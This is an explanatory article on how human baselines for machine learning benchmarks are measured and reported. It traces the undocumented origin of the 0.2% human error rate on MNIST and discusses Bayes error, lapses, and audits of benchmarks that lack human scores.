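# Human Baselines in Machine Learning: Comparing People and Models on the Same Test Items

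## What a human baseline measures

A human baseline is the measured score of a described group of people on the items of a benchmark. Researchers compare the scores of machine learning models with it, and they need one to support a claim that a model is "near human" or "superhuman" at a task. Baselines are often missing. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found no human score in 52 of 101 papers that introduced benchmarks for answering questions about images. A paper that only describes its task as easy for people has not measured a baseline.

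### Benchmarks, answer keys and error rates

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. MNIST, a widely used benchmark from the 1990s, consists of 70,000 greyscale images, each 28 by 28 pixels, of single digits handwritten by American census workers and high-school students. A model learns from a training set of 60,000 images and is scored on a test set of the other 10,000. The sets are kept separate because a model can memorise its training images, and a good score on those would reveal little about how it handles new ones.

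Suppose a test image shows a digit with a straight stem and a small loop at the top that almost closes. The item is this image with its ten possible answers, 0 to 9. The answer key holds only one label for it. If that label is 4, an answer of 9 is wrong, however reasonable it may look. The error rate is the share of items on which a person or model disagrees with the key, and accuracy is one minus that share. The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so an error rate of 0.2%, a common figure for people on handwritten digits, means 20 images.

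*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) likens this arrangement to an intelligence test, with the model as test taker, the image as test item and the performance score as test score. Psychologists use validity theory, an established body of methods, to justify what they infer from a test score, and the paper argues that benchmark scores need the same care. An error rate on 10,000 images describes performance on those images only. Concluding that the model reads handwriting better than people do requires generalizing from those images to other handwriting, and from the people who took the test to people in general.

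### Three uses of a human score

The most modest use of a human score is to show that people can solve the task. *StateSight* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning for models that take both images and text, includes answers from thirty adults to the same 60 items. The paper states that this convenience sample tests whether the items are interpretable and does not estimate a population's ability.

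A human score can also serve as a reference level for how well a certain kind of person does. It then matters a good deal who was tested. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for tracking the general abilities of AI systems, calls for a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would work with the same instructions, response format and tools as the models.

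The boldest use of a human score is as a ceiling that no person or model can exceed. *Deriving a Quantitative Relationship Between Resolution and Human Classification Error* (2019) says practitioners assume that the lowest error rate of human experts is a good approximation of the lowest error rate possible. The paper suggests that for X-rays, this could be the average error rate of the top five specialists in the field.

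In a hypothetical test, ten people answer 100 items. Exactly two people miss each item, and the misses are spread evenly, so each person scores 80%. Because eight people solved each item, the designers can truthfully report that people solve 100% of the benchmark. A model that scores 90% is therefore ten points below or above "human performance", depending on which of the two figures is used as the baseline.

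The 100% also doesn't show where the ceiling is. Suppose some items resemble the digit with the half-closed loop. Among ten people, a few will pick 4 and match the key by luck, so the item will count as solvable even though no one could match the key consistently across many such items.

*ARC-AGI-2* is a set of puzzles in which the test taker works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public and kept only those that at least two people solved. As a group, people therefore solved 100% of the tasks in the set. But the average success rate per task was only 75%, and over all attempts people completed 66% of the test grids they tried.

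The two-person rule is lenient when many people try a task. If 30% of the population can solve a puzzle and ten people attempt it, the chance that at least two succeed is 1 − 0.7¹⁰ − 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹, or about 85%. Between two and ten people attempted each task in the final set. The 66% is also an odd reference level, because Chollet and colleagues counted any view of a task longer than five seconds as an attempt. A participant who looked for ten seconds and moved on lowered the score as much as one who worked for five minutes and got it wrong. These details don't weaken the argument that people can do the puzzles, but they make it hard to say what "the human score" on them is.

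The gap can also be small. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people tested on the hidden puzzles of the earlier ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, and that every puzzle was solved by at least one of them. The later *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) keeps the two purposes separate. It reports that people can solve 100% of its interactive puzzles, and it uses a separate measurement, the number of actions people need, for the comparison with models.

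### Felt ease and measured accuracy

"People are right 99.8% of the time" is a measurement that presupposes particular people, particular items, an answer key and a count of the answers that disagree with it, whereas "people find this easy" describes how quickly and effortlessly they answer.

Psychologists call the feeling of ease *processing fluency*. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* gives the example of students leaving an exam, some of whom infer from how easy the questions felt that they did well. They are right often enough to keep trusting the feeling, but they are sometimes badly wrong.

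Benchmark designers run the same risk when they judge items by eye. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) set out to collect questions that people find simple but leading models still get wrong. Reviewers accepted a question only if it seemed easy to solve with common sense or perception and without expertise. Four people then answered each of 315 such questions, with pen and paper but no calculator or search engine. Their accuracy was 80.3%, and on about a fifth of the questions, fewer than three of the four were right.

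After the designers dropped those questions and audited the rest for ambiguity and wrong answer keys, 136 remained, and people answered them with 90.8% accuracy. This probably overstates human accuracy somewhat, because the same answers were used to choose the questions and to compute the score, and no surviving question could have more than one miss. People still got 50 of the 544 answers wrong, even though the questions were short and reviewers had picked them for their simplicity. Kelly and colleagues attributed all 50 misses to human error and none to ambiguous wording. The typical answer took about a minute.

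With digits, the feeling of ease is even less informative because errors are so rare. Someone with a true error rate of 0.2% who labels 500 images has a 37% chance of making no mistakes. With an error rate of 0.5%, the chance is still 8%. Both people would call the task easy, and neither could tell from the experience which error rate they had. But a comparison with a good digit classifier depends on differences of this size.

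### Irreducible error

Even the most able and careful person would make some errors, because some items don't contain enough information to determine the right answer. Suppose that, of all the people who produce exactly the same pixels as the digit with the half-closed loop, 70% meant a 4 and 30% meant a 9. The best possible answer would be 4, and it would be wrong 30% of the time.

The error that remains for the best possible guesser is the irreducible error, or Bayes error. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, define it as the lowest expected error that any classifier can reach. For a choice between two labels it has a simple form. Write η(x) for the probability that the right label for image x is 4 and not 9. The best guesser picks the likelier label and errs with probability min{η(x), 1 − η(x)}, and the Bayes error is the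 average of this quantity over all images:

Err* = E[min{η(x), 1 − η(x)}]

If one image in a hundred is as ambiguous as the half-closed loop and the others leave no doubt, the Bayes error is 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.3%. That is more than the 0.2% error rate people supposedly achieve on digits, so even a very small share of doubtful images matters.

The Bayes error is useful because it separates a model's weakness from the task's difficulty, as Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026) point out in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*. It differs widely between tasks. Ishida and colleagues expect it to be low for everyday images, citing a 2013 network with a test error of 0.21% on MNIST, and higher for medical images, where even trained technologists can disagree about the right label. A model whose error falls below the Bayes error is suspect, because its developers may have fitted it to the test set.

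The definition also shows why human performance should not be treated as a ceiling. A person who labels images is a classifier, so if they see the same information as the model, their long-run error rate cannot be lower than the Bayes error, but it can be higher. Human error is therefore an upper bound on the Bayes error, and the assumption that good experts come close to the Bayes error may not hold in a given field.

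It failed, for example, on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories such as cats and ships. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) examines an estimate of the Bayes error that replaces η(x) with the share of people choosing each label, based on about 50 people per image. On a two-category version of the task, the estimate was higher than an image model's test error of 0.05%. The true Bayes error cannot be higher than an error rate that a model achieves. Ushio and colleagues attribute the result to the original labels having been assigned before the photographs were shrunk, whereas the 50 people saw only the shrunken versions. Their disagreement measured how hard the shrunken images were for people, and the model could get more information from the same pixels.

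Kang and colleagues gave people 960 questions about images and let them read the question first and look at the image for as long as they liked. Each of the 20 models in the study still correctly answered between 32 and 71 items that most people missed. The paper therefore recommends this condition as a standard reference and warns against treating it as a human ceiling.

### Lapses

People also make mistakes on items they can recognise, such as when they look away or see a 4 and press 5. These errors are called lapses, and they are unrelated to how difficult the items are.

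Researchers in psychophysics, who measure how responses depend on physical stimuli, have had to build lapses into their equations. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, write the probability of a correct response to a stimulus of strength x as

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)F(x)

where γ is the success rate of pure guessing, F rises from 0 to 1 as the stimulus gets stronger, and λ is the lapse rate. However clear the stimulus, accuracy stops at 1 − λ. Their illustration is an observer in an experiment of 300 trials who has made no mistake on the strongest stimulus, blinks on the very last trial, has to guess and guesses wrong. Accuracy on that stimulus drops from 100% to 98%. If the researcher fits a curve that leaves no room for lapses, the slope of the curve falls by nearly half, from 1.045 to 0.560, because of the one blink. With λ free to vary, the slope hardly moves. Near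 perfect performance a single slip can badly distort the picture of what someone is able to see.

Inattention lowers accuracy more when there are more possible answers. Bak and Pillow (2018), in *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses*, model a lapse as a response that does not depend on the stimulus. With two options, such a response is right by chance half the time, so inattention on 5% of trials caps accuracy at 97.5%, as *Psychophysical measurements in children* calculates. With ten digits to choose from, about nine in ten lapses produce errors.

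Slips of the hand can add noticeably to a person's error rate. *Reducing number entry errors* puts the chance of hitting a wrong key while entering a number at probably between 1% and 5%, perhaps lower for relaxed professionals. *Unreliable numbers* cites laboratory work in which people typed about 3.5% of numbers wrong without noticing. Neither figure comes from labelling images, and a typed number usually has several digits, so the figures do not apply directly to image labelling. But a slip rate of only 1% would produce 100 wrong labels on the MNIST test set, five times the 20 that an error rate of 0.2% allows. Someone who recognised every digit might well exceed that rate if they could not correct their keystrokes.

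Researchers cannot tell from the answers alone which errors were lapses. One remedy is to add catch trials, which are items so easy that a wrong answer almost certainly means the person was not paying attention.

The reasons for human errors hardly mattered when models were poor. A simple linear classifier misreads about 12% of the MNIST test images, or 1,200 of them. If people misread ten images through slips and another ten because the handwriting is illegible, the comparison comes out the same with or without those twenty. A network with an error rate of 0.21% misreads only 21 images. If people misread 40, the whole difference of 19 could be slips by people who see the digits as well as the network does. Those slips should count if a post office is deciding whether to replace its human sorters, since a mistyped postcode sends a letter to the wrong town, but not if the question is whether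 people can recognise the digits.

### What has to match

Two scores are comparable only if five things match or are at least recorded: the items, the answer key, the task and its scoring, the test conditions, and the reference group, meaning the people whom "human" refers to. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, set out similar requirements, including matched trials and a proper description of the participants. A mismatch can favour either side. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a critique of language-understanding benchmarks, found enough faults in them to reject the claim that the language models of the time outperformed people, and concluded that the same faults ruled out claiming the opposite.

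## Handwritten digits: where the human error rate came from

Researchers tested people on single characters long before MNIST existed. In 1960 the psychologist Ulric Neisser and his colleague Paul Weene asked people to identify hand-printed characters. They excluded one of their ten participants for being short-sighted, which was reasonable in a test of reading but narrows the group of people the result describes.

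Published human error rates on handwritten digits differ by a factor of more than ten. Researchers measured rates between 1.5% and 2.6% on digits from American envelopes, while the usual figure for MNIST is 0.2%. Part of that gap is surely real, because the envelope digits are in worse condition. But the envelope figures come from tests with a known number of people and images, whereas the 1995 paper that later authors cite for the MNIST figure gives no method.

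### Digits cut from envelopes

Much of this history took place at AT&T Bell Laboratories, where a group of researchers built programs to read handwriting. *Learning Algorithms for Classification* (LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, 1995) describes the data they used. Their first database held 1,200 digits, which twelve friends of the researchers had written in boxes. Programs soon read more than 99% of the test digits correctly, so the group stopped using the database because it was too easy.

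They then turned to ZIP codes from real mail. The US Postal Service and its consultants supplied the images, and 2,007 single digits became the test set of a collection now known as USPS. An algorithm had split the ZIP codes into digits, sometimes in the wrong place, which left stray ink in the image or cut off part of the digit. The upright stroke of a 7, separated from the rest, looks like a 1 but is still labeled 7. LeCun and colleagues estimated that about 2% of the test set, or around 40 images, consisted of such "butchered" characters. They removed the worst examples from the training data but kept the damaged test images to stay objective.

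Two members of the AT&T group labelled all 2,007 test digits by hand. *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance* (Simard, Le Cun and Denker, 1992) reported that the two disagreed with the answer key on 2.5% of the digits, or about 50 images. The paper mainly described a method for comparing images that ignores small shifts, rotations and changes in line thickness. The method had an error rate of 2.6% on the same digits, and 2.4% after an adjustment, which put it within about two images of the human result. Simard and colleagues used the human result to indicate how difficult the test set was, and noted that methods with error rates below 0.5% on other digit collections barely got below 4% on this one.

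They also scored one person's labels against the other's and again found 2.5% disagreement. If the two people had missed entirely different images, about 50 each, they would have disagreed on about 100. The two people disagreed on only about 50, so at least 25 of each person's misses must have been on the same images. Random slips would almost never coincide that often, so the shared misses probably came from problems in the images or the key, such as a 7 reduced to its upright stroke.

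Chaaban and Scheessele repeated the test in 2007. Their paper, *Human Performance on the USPS Database*, credits the 2.5% figure to a 1991 technical report by Bromley and Säckinger of AT&T. They could not find a copy, and neither Bromley nor Säckinger could produce one when contacted. Bromley and Säckinger may be the two group members whom Simard and colleagues mention, but neither paper identifies those members.

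In 2002, Dong and two colleagues measured a lower human error rate on the same digits, 1.51%, or about 30 images. According to Chaaban and Scheessele, four people received the digits printed on white paper, about 120 to a page, and wrote down an answer for each. Someone then typed the answers into a spreadsheet. Chaaban and Scheessele objected that a reader could settle a difficult digit by comparing it with others on the page, and that someone had to read the handwritten answers, which is the same task being tested.

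The first objection could explain a low error rate, especially if neighbouring digits came from the same envelope and so were written by the same person. The second is a less convincing explanation, because nearly all the answers were correct, and misreading them would mostly have turned correct answers into wrong ones and raised the error rate.

Chaaban and Scheessele tested four undergraduates with normal or corrected vision. The students saw one digit at a time on a screen and chose an answer with the mouse, even if they found the image ambiguous. Each worked through all 2,007 digits in three sessions of about an hour and earned $30. The average error rate was 2.57%. Three students made 47 errors each, and the fourth made 65.

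Four of the images had wrong labels in the answer key, as Dong and colleagues had already reported. Removing them lowers the average error rate to 2.37% but doesn't change any student's number of correct answers. All four students had therefore disagreed with the key on all four images, and the original score counted these 16 sensible answers as errors.

Chaaban and Scheessele attributed the gap between 1.51% and 2.37%, about 17 digits per person, to the flaws in the printed test. That may be right, but the two studies also tested different people, and only four each. Answering with a mouse could also have contributed, because a click on the wrong button counts as a misreading, whereas someone writing on paper can see the answer and correct it.

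The damaged images may matter more than any of this. There were around 40 of them, and three of the four students missed 43 digits each once the wrong labels were gone. Readers can't all have missed every damaged image, since they will guess some fragments correctly and a score of 30 misses would otherwise be impossible. Still, the algorithm that cut up the ZIP codes probably caused a good part of the "human error" on USPS.

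*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, similarly contrasts the two datasets, stating that people find a noticeable share of the USPS digits unrecognisable but recognise essentially all the MNIST digits. The human error rate should therefore be much lower on MNIST, but it is unclear how much lower, because "essentially all" could mean 99.5% or 99.8%.

### How MNIST was put together

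The AT&T group wanted more data because its test set had only 2,007 digits. At error rates around 3%, or 60 misses, LeCun and colleagues were uncomfortable with the statistical uncertainty. A larger collection came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which organised a competition around it. Paid census workers had written the training digits, and high-school students, whom LeCun and colleagues call uncooperative, had written the test digits. Many competitors had error rates below 1% on census workers' digits they had held out, but did much worse on the students' digits, some of which were very ambiguous.

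MNIST, short for "modified NIST", mixes the two groups of writers. The AT&T researchers split the 58,527 student digits by writer, putting those of 250 students into a new training set and those of the other 250 into a new test set. They then added digits by census workers to bring each set to 60,000 images, so almost half of each set came from students. They used only the first 10,000 test images in their experiments, and these became the standard test set.

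*Machine-assisted human classification of segmented characters for OCR testing and training* (1993) describes preparing test sets with a NIST recognition program. It points out that single characters can be ambiguous because of faulty segmentation or the writer's handwriting, and that four ambiguous shapes would be enough to represent all ten digits. It concludes that an accuracy rate on such characters is meaningless without human performance on the same characters.

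The paper also describes a cleaning procedure that gives every image a verified label or rejects it. If the rejected images are the ones people struggle to read, the human error rate will be lower on the remaining images than on all the handwriting originally collected.

### The trail of the 0.2% figure

LeCun and colleagues gave a human error rate for MNIST, but only in passing. Their paper compares about a dozen classifiers. The best, a committee of three neural networks, had an error rate of 0.7%, and the runner-up had 0.9%. They write, "This can be compared to our estimate of human performance, 0.2%."

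The text does not state how many people took part, how many images they saw or under what conditions. A rate of 0.2% could come from 20 misses in 10,000 images or from a single miss in 500, which would be much weaker evidence. There might also have been no formal test, and researchers could have reached the same number by looking through the 70 images that their best program missed and finding 20 of them illegible. Nothing in the text favours one of these explanations over the others.

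In 1995, a rough estimate of the human error rate was good enough. The best program missed 70 images, so it plainly had room for improvement whether people would have missed 10 or 40.

In *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition*, Keysers (2007) compares four leading digit classifiers. He puts the human error rate at about 0.2% and adds that it has not been determined for the whole test set. This caveat does not appear in the 1995 paper. Keysers may have heard it from someone involved, since Simard had supplied him with data, but he doesn't give a source. If the caveat is accurate, people labelled at most part of the 10,000 images.

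Keysers cites the earlier paper by Simard and colleagues for the figure, rather than the 1995 one, though the earlier paper reports results only on USPS and NIST digits and none on MNIST. His table of results also credits it with an error rate of 1.1% on MNIST for its method of comparing images, but that result, too, is in the 1995 paper. The most likely explanation is that Keysers cited the paper that introduced the method when he meant the one that tested it on MNIST, and gave the same citation for the human figure. He also lists a 1994 conference paper by much of the same AT&T team, so the estimate may have appeared in print a little before 1995.

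By 2012, researchers were treating the figure as a target. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) averaged the outputs of 35 neural networks and misclassified 23 of the 10,000 test images. They call this "near-human performance" and the first time an artificial method came close to the human error rate of about 0.2%. They cite the 1995 paper but don't mention that its figure was an estimate.

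Cireşan and colleagues printed all 23 of their model's misses, but nobody can inspect the 20 human misses, which may never have existed as a list of images. The difference of three is much smaller than the chance variation in a count of 20. Cireşan and colleagues also note that many of the 23 images have broken or strange strokes or wrong labels. A person who correctly reads a mislabeled digit is also marked wrong.

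*An Improved Nearest Neighbour Classifier* (Setterqvist, Kruglyak and Forchheimer, 2022) is still more definite. It states that the human error rate on MNIST "is measured to around 0.2%", and it too cites the 1995 paper, where the figure was an estimate. It cites no human test on all 10,000 images, and neither do Keysers or Cireşan and colleagues.

Meanwhile, programs' error rates had fallen below the human figure. *Random errors are not necessarily politically neutral* (2020), which is about misread digits on ballot papers, gives 0.18% as the best error rate on MNIST at the time. The paper does not conclude that the program outperformed people, although the figures, taken at face value, give it two fewer errors. It warns that MNIST is well studied and well curated, and suggests that an electoral process with human inspection may achieve better accuracy overall.

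### The "Human" bar for NIST digits

Given Keysers's citation, the 0.2% could still come from the 1992 paper. Simard and colleagues' chart of error rates on NIST digits has a bar labeled "Human", but they give no number for it in the text and do not say whom they tested. Setterqvist and colleagues read the bar as more than 1.5%.

That is more than seven times the MNIST figure, and the difference between the two test sets doesn't fully explain the gap. If people misread 1.5% of the students' digits and none of the census workers', they would misread about 0.75% of an even mixture, which is still nearly four times the MNIST figure. This calculation is rough, because the standard test set is only part of the full mixture and the AT&T group also resized the images. But it makes the bar a very unlikely source of the 0.2%.

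The human error rate may come from an experiment at NIST. NIST's report on a second character-recognition conference has a section on human classification of the tests from the first conference.

Setterqvist and colleagues have since used the human error rate from the 1992 chart as a baseline for another dataset, EMNIST, a newer collection made from NIST's handwriting samples. Their classifier misread 0.42% of the 40,000 digits in the EMNIST test set, and they conclude that it significantly outperforms people. On MNIST, the same method misread 0.48%, compared with the quoted 0.2% for people.

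One method has more than twice the human error rate on one set of NIST digits and less than a third of it on another, though its own error rate is nearly the same on both. The reversal comes from the human figures, neither of which comes from a documented test of people on those images.

### A comparison with tested people

Cireşan and colleagues made a second, much better supported claim about human performance in the same 2012 paper. They also trained their networks on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which consists of colour photographs that each show one road sign. The photographs vary greatly in lighting and contrast, and some are only 15 pixels wide. Stallkamp and colleagues, who built the benchmark, had tested people on it.

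The networks misclassified 68 of the 12,569 test images, or 0.54%. People's error rate was twice as high, which would mean about 136 errors on the same images. The gap is 68 images, compared with three on MNIST. If the participants labelled a fair number of images, chance cannot explain a difference this large.

The result also shows how far off an estimate of human error might have been. People's error rate on road signs was about 1.1%, more than five times the rate quoted for digits, though most people would presumably call road signs easy. If someone had assumed a human error rate of 0.2% for signs too, the same networks would have looked clearly worse than people. The comparison doesn't show that the networks would beat drivers on the road, who can watch a sign get larger and clearer as they approach.

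### Digits that look alike

Keysers collected the MNIST test images that at least one of his four classifiers misread. He found 3s and 5s, 4s and 9s, and 8s and 9s among them that nobody could tell apart from the image alone, and he concluded that the irreducible error on MNIST is above zero. One image is labeled 9, but Keysers suggests that one might prefer a classifier that labels it a 4, even though this would count as an error.

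The four classifiers made between 42 and 63 errors each, but there were only eight images that all four misread, or 0.08% of the test set. If people also misread most of these, plus a few others that are hard to read and a few more through slips, their error rate would be near 0.2%, so the quoted figure is plausible. But the overlap can't replace a measurement, because programs that learned from the same training images can share weaknesses that people lack, and people may misread images that every program reads correctly.

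Cireşan and colleagues' networks also confused 4 and 9, more often than any other pair, when tested on a larger set of 58,000 NIST digits. *Random errors are not necessarily politically neutral* mentions 1 and 7 as another easily confused pair.

However, tables of machine errors are an unreliable guide to human errors. Simard and colleagues open their paper with a 9 that, compared pixel by pixel, is closer to a certain 4 than to another 9. The two 9s differ mainly in slight rotation and line thickness, which hardly bother a human reader. A program that compares raw pixels gets this image wrong even though the image contains all the information needed. The digit with the half-closed loop is different because even a human reader lacks the information needed to identify it.

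### People who did label MNIST images

Some later studies showed MNIST images to people for other reasons. In *Controversial Stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) recruited 30 people online to judge artificial images on which neural networks disagree, mixed with 100 ordinary MNIST test images. Participants rated the probability that each of the ten digits was present, on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. They could give high ratings to several digits or to none.

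Golan and colleagues monitored accuracy on the ordinary images to detect careless participants. They found no reason to exclude anyone, but their preprint does not report the accuracy. Even if it did, 100 images would be too few to check the 0.2% error rate. If people consistently misread 20 of the 10,000 test images, a random sample of 100 has an 82% chance of containing none of them. More participants would not help, because they would all see the same 100 images. Most of the errors in such a sample would be lapses.

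*Deriving a Quantitative Relationship Between Resolution and Human Classification Error* describes an experiment that drew on a much larger pool of images. The software picked held-out MNIST images at random, shrank each to a random size between 1 and 28 pixels a side, and displayed it about eight centimetres wide. Participants clicked on one of the ten digits, or on an extra button if they could not recognise the image. Clicking the extra button counted as an error.

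Most of the labels from such an experiment are for shrunken images. Suppose participants gave 10,000 labels, as many as the MNIST test set has images, spread evenly over 28 sizes. Only about 360 labels would be for full-resolution images. With an error rate of 0.2%, the expected number of errors among them would be less than one.

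## Why many benchmarks report no human score

Kang and colleagues counted 52 papers without a human score among those introducing the 101 benchmarks that VLMEvalKit, an open-source toolkit for testing models on questions about images, covered in January 2026. The other 49 papers report a human baseline of some kind, but 28 of them give a score without the number of participants, so only about a fifth of the 101 papers state how many people took the test. One paper states a time limit for participants, and one gives the screen resolution.

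### How the audit worked

For each paper, Kang and colleagues filled in 14 fields, such as whether a human baseline exists, how many people took part and how long they could look at the image. GPT-4o, a language model, retrieved the papers and located the relevant passages. One author then checked every field against the paper, which is a good way to catch invented details but a weaker way to catch omissions. If GPT-4o missed a human score in an appendix, the author would have had to find it without help, so the true number of missing baselines could be slightly below 52.

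An empty field shows only that a paper didn't report that item. Kang and colleagues describe a gap in documentation and accept that the human studies behind the published scores may have been careful. Some authors may also have tested people and left out the result. The audit covers one kind of benchmark in one toolkit, so its figure of about half is not an estimate for machine learning as a whole. But the shortage extends beyond images. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build AI agents, describes baselines without AI as rare among benchmarks for agents.

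Of the 47 numerical human scores in the audit, 40 are above 70%, and authors often use them to motivate the benchmark. This may partly explain the missing scores. If the purpose of a human score is to show that people can do the task, authors who think this is obvious have little reason to collect one. Authors who got a disappointing human score may also have been less inclined to publish it. Both explanations are guesses, because none of the audit's 14 fields records why a baseline is missing.

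### Reasons that authors state, and likely ones

A benchmark may omit a human score because its answer key already comes from a person. *FactoryBench* (2026), which tests understanding of industrial machines, gives this reason. An expert worked through a set of items with instruments and no time limit, and the expert's verified answers became the key. Scoring the expert against that key would give a meaningless 100%, so the paper reports no human score for these items and warns readers not to infer one. The team also graded a human attempt with the benchmark's grader, on a separate run of 60 items, but lost the item-by-item results before release.

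This reasoning works only for the expert who wrote the key. For example, the four students who read the envelope digits disagreed with the key on about 2.6% of them. Other benchmark authors may assume that people would score 100% because people supplied the labels, but this would be true only if a new person, without the labellers' time or tools, gave the same answers. How many authors assume this is unknown.

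Authors may also skip the human test because they think the task is easy, though this too is an inference about their motives. Such judgements can be wrong. Of the 315 supposedly easy questions that Kelly and colleagues tried out for *Humanity's First Exam*, 64 were too hard for at least two of the four people.

Another likely obstacle is the number of answers needed when people hardly ever make mistakes. To show with 95% confidence that the human error rate is below 0.2%, a researcher would need about 1,500 independent answers with no errors, because 0.998¹⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.05, or about 2,400 answers with one error. This could discourage someone who works with handwritten digits, but it doesn't explain the gaps in the audit well. Kang and colleagues' own participants answered at most 81% of questions correctly, even under the best viewing conditions. At that level, 1,500 independent answers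 determine accuracy to within about two percentage points, and a few hundred give a rough figure.

Some authors do mention money. *BenchBrowser* (2026), a tool for finding benchmark items that match a given use, cites annotation cost as the reason for keeping its human evaluation small. Participants made 4,200 judgements about whether search results were relevant. This evaluation was not a human baseline, and it doesn't show that cost is why other papers lack one.

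A baseline for short questions can be fairly cheap. Kang and colleagues paid their online participants $14 an hour and rejected submissions that took longer than 140 minutes. At that rate, the 100 people in the main online analysis earned at most about $3,300 in total, or 14 cents for each of their nearly 24,000 answers. That total excludes platform fees, the in-person sessions and the researchers' time. The main analysis included only 100 of the 153 people who started the online study, because 33 did not finish in time and another 20 belonged to a pilot. The researchers also needed approval from an ethics board, which takes time even when the risk to participants is small.

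Long tasks are much more expensive. *AppSci-Bench* had two people attempt each task, with a soft limit of four hours per attempt. Each task could therefore take up to about eight hours of skilled work for two scores, which give little indication of how much people vary.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, calls for an explanation when a report has no human baseline. Reports with a baseline should describe the participants' time limit and resources, any important differences from the models' test, and the statistical uncertainty of the human score. If the 101 papers had explained missing baselines in this way, an auditor could also have counted the reasons.

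### Ranking models without people

Many authors probably leave out a human score because they only want to know which model is better. This reason is also an inference, but it is the best defence of the practice. If one model answers 900 of 1,000 items correctly and another answers 870, the first is 30 items ahead whether people would get 800 or 990.

Some of the most influential benchmark results compared programs with each other, and a human score would not have changed them. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes two. In 1987, a speech benchmark from DARPA, a research agency of the US military, showed that advanced AI methods could not outperform simple statistical ones, which helped to dry up funding for the field. In 2012, a neural network easily beat other programs at classifying the photographs in the ImageNet benchmark, and interest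 in the field returned.

A bad human score can also do more harm than no score. If the 1995 paper had not given its 0.2% estimate for MNIST, the researchers who later claimed "near-human performance" would have had to test people themselves or drop the claim.

On this view, a missing baseline matters only when someone makes a claim about people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* fits this view, since it calls for human baselines to judge how close AI systems are to human level. The view is sensible, but other researchers often make such claims years after the benchmark is published. If they don't test people themselves, they have to rely on whatever human figures already exist.

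*CogArena* (2026) illustrates the risk of reusing published human scores. It compares AI agents with people on versions of psychology experiments. The team set four of the human baselines itself and took the rest from published studies, so none come from people who did these versions. In the visual recognition task, the images are probably easier than the photographs in the original study, so a person would likely score above the "human" baseline. An agent that matches the baseline may therefore still be worse than people. The team documents such differences for each task, which tells readers the direction of the error, but measuring its size would require testing people.

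*AppSci-Bench* also compares an agent with people recruited to do the same tasks. They could question the same simulated business user as the agent, and the benchmark graded their work by the same procedure. The agent scored below the better of the two people on most tasks, and on three tasks it did no better than either of them. A single human score would have hidden how much the comparison depends on which person serves as the baseline. The agent's score is also the mean of three successful attempts, which would inflate it if failed attempts were left out.

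### *Humanity's First Exam*

Kelly and colleagues, a team at Google, describe their benchmark as a set of elementary tasks that people can easily solve. This is a claim about people, so it requires human data under the defenders' rule. The team collected some, and it supports parts of the description better than others.

The team started with social media posts about models' elementary mistakes. From these and other simple questions, it defined 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects or sorting a list, and wrote new questions for each. It kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and if reviewers judged it simple to explain, easy for people and embarrassing for a model to miss. This left 321 questions.

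The team then wrote variants of each question by changing details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. Each variant also had to make at least one model fail. The team dropped six questions because it could not write four such variants for them, which left 315 for people to try. It then dropped the 64 that at least two people missed, which left 251.

A quality audit then removed 115 of these 251 questions along with their variants. The final benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families, each made up of an original question and three variants.

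The size of that last cut raises doubts about the earlier scoring of people. A reviewer had blamed 244 of the 248 wrong human answers on the person and only four on the question or the key. Yet the audit later rejected nearly half of the questions that people had passed, for faults such as ambiguous wording, unclear pictures and wrong keys. The two findings can both be right, because some families failed the audit over variants that people never saw, and people can match the key on an ambiguous question. But some of the 244 "human errors" may have come from reasonable readings of flawed questions.

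Eighteen models answered each of the 544 prompts six times. The five best were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. Kelly and colleagues were more interested in consistency, so their main measure is the chance that a model gets all 16 attempts right, four on each prompt in a family. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%, and the top five averaged 85.8%. A small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored lowest at 18.6%, though it almost always got at least one of the 16 attempts right. About three quarters of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, for example by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction.

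On single attempts at all 544 prompts, 12 of the 18 models scored higher than people, who scored 90.8% on the 136 original questions. The prompts differ, but the stronger models scored about the same on originals and variants. The selection also favoured people, because every question included was one that some earlier model had got wrong. Kelly and colleagues note that people can make clerical slips without a calculator. The models had no external tools either, though they could write out long chains of reasoning.

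The main measure, consistency, has no human score because each person gave one answer to an original question and nobody tried the variants. If a person had an independent 90.8% chance of being right on each attempt, the chance of 16 correct answers in a row would be 0.908¹⁶, or about 21%. If people instead always solved some families and always failed the rest, they would be fully correct on about 91% of families. Sixteen of the 18 models score between these two figures, so those models could be either more or less consistent than people.

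Kelly and colleagues list the lack of a human test among their limitations. Their results still show that models fail inconsistently on simple questions, which matters to anyone who wants to rely on these models, but they don't show that people would be more consistent.

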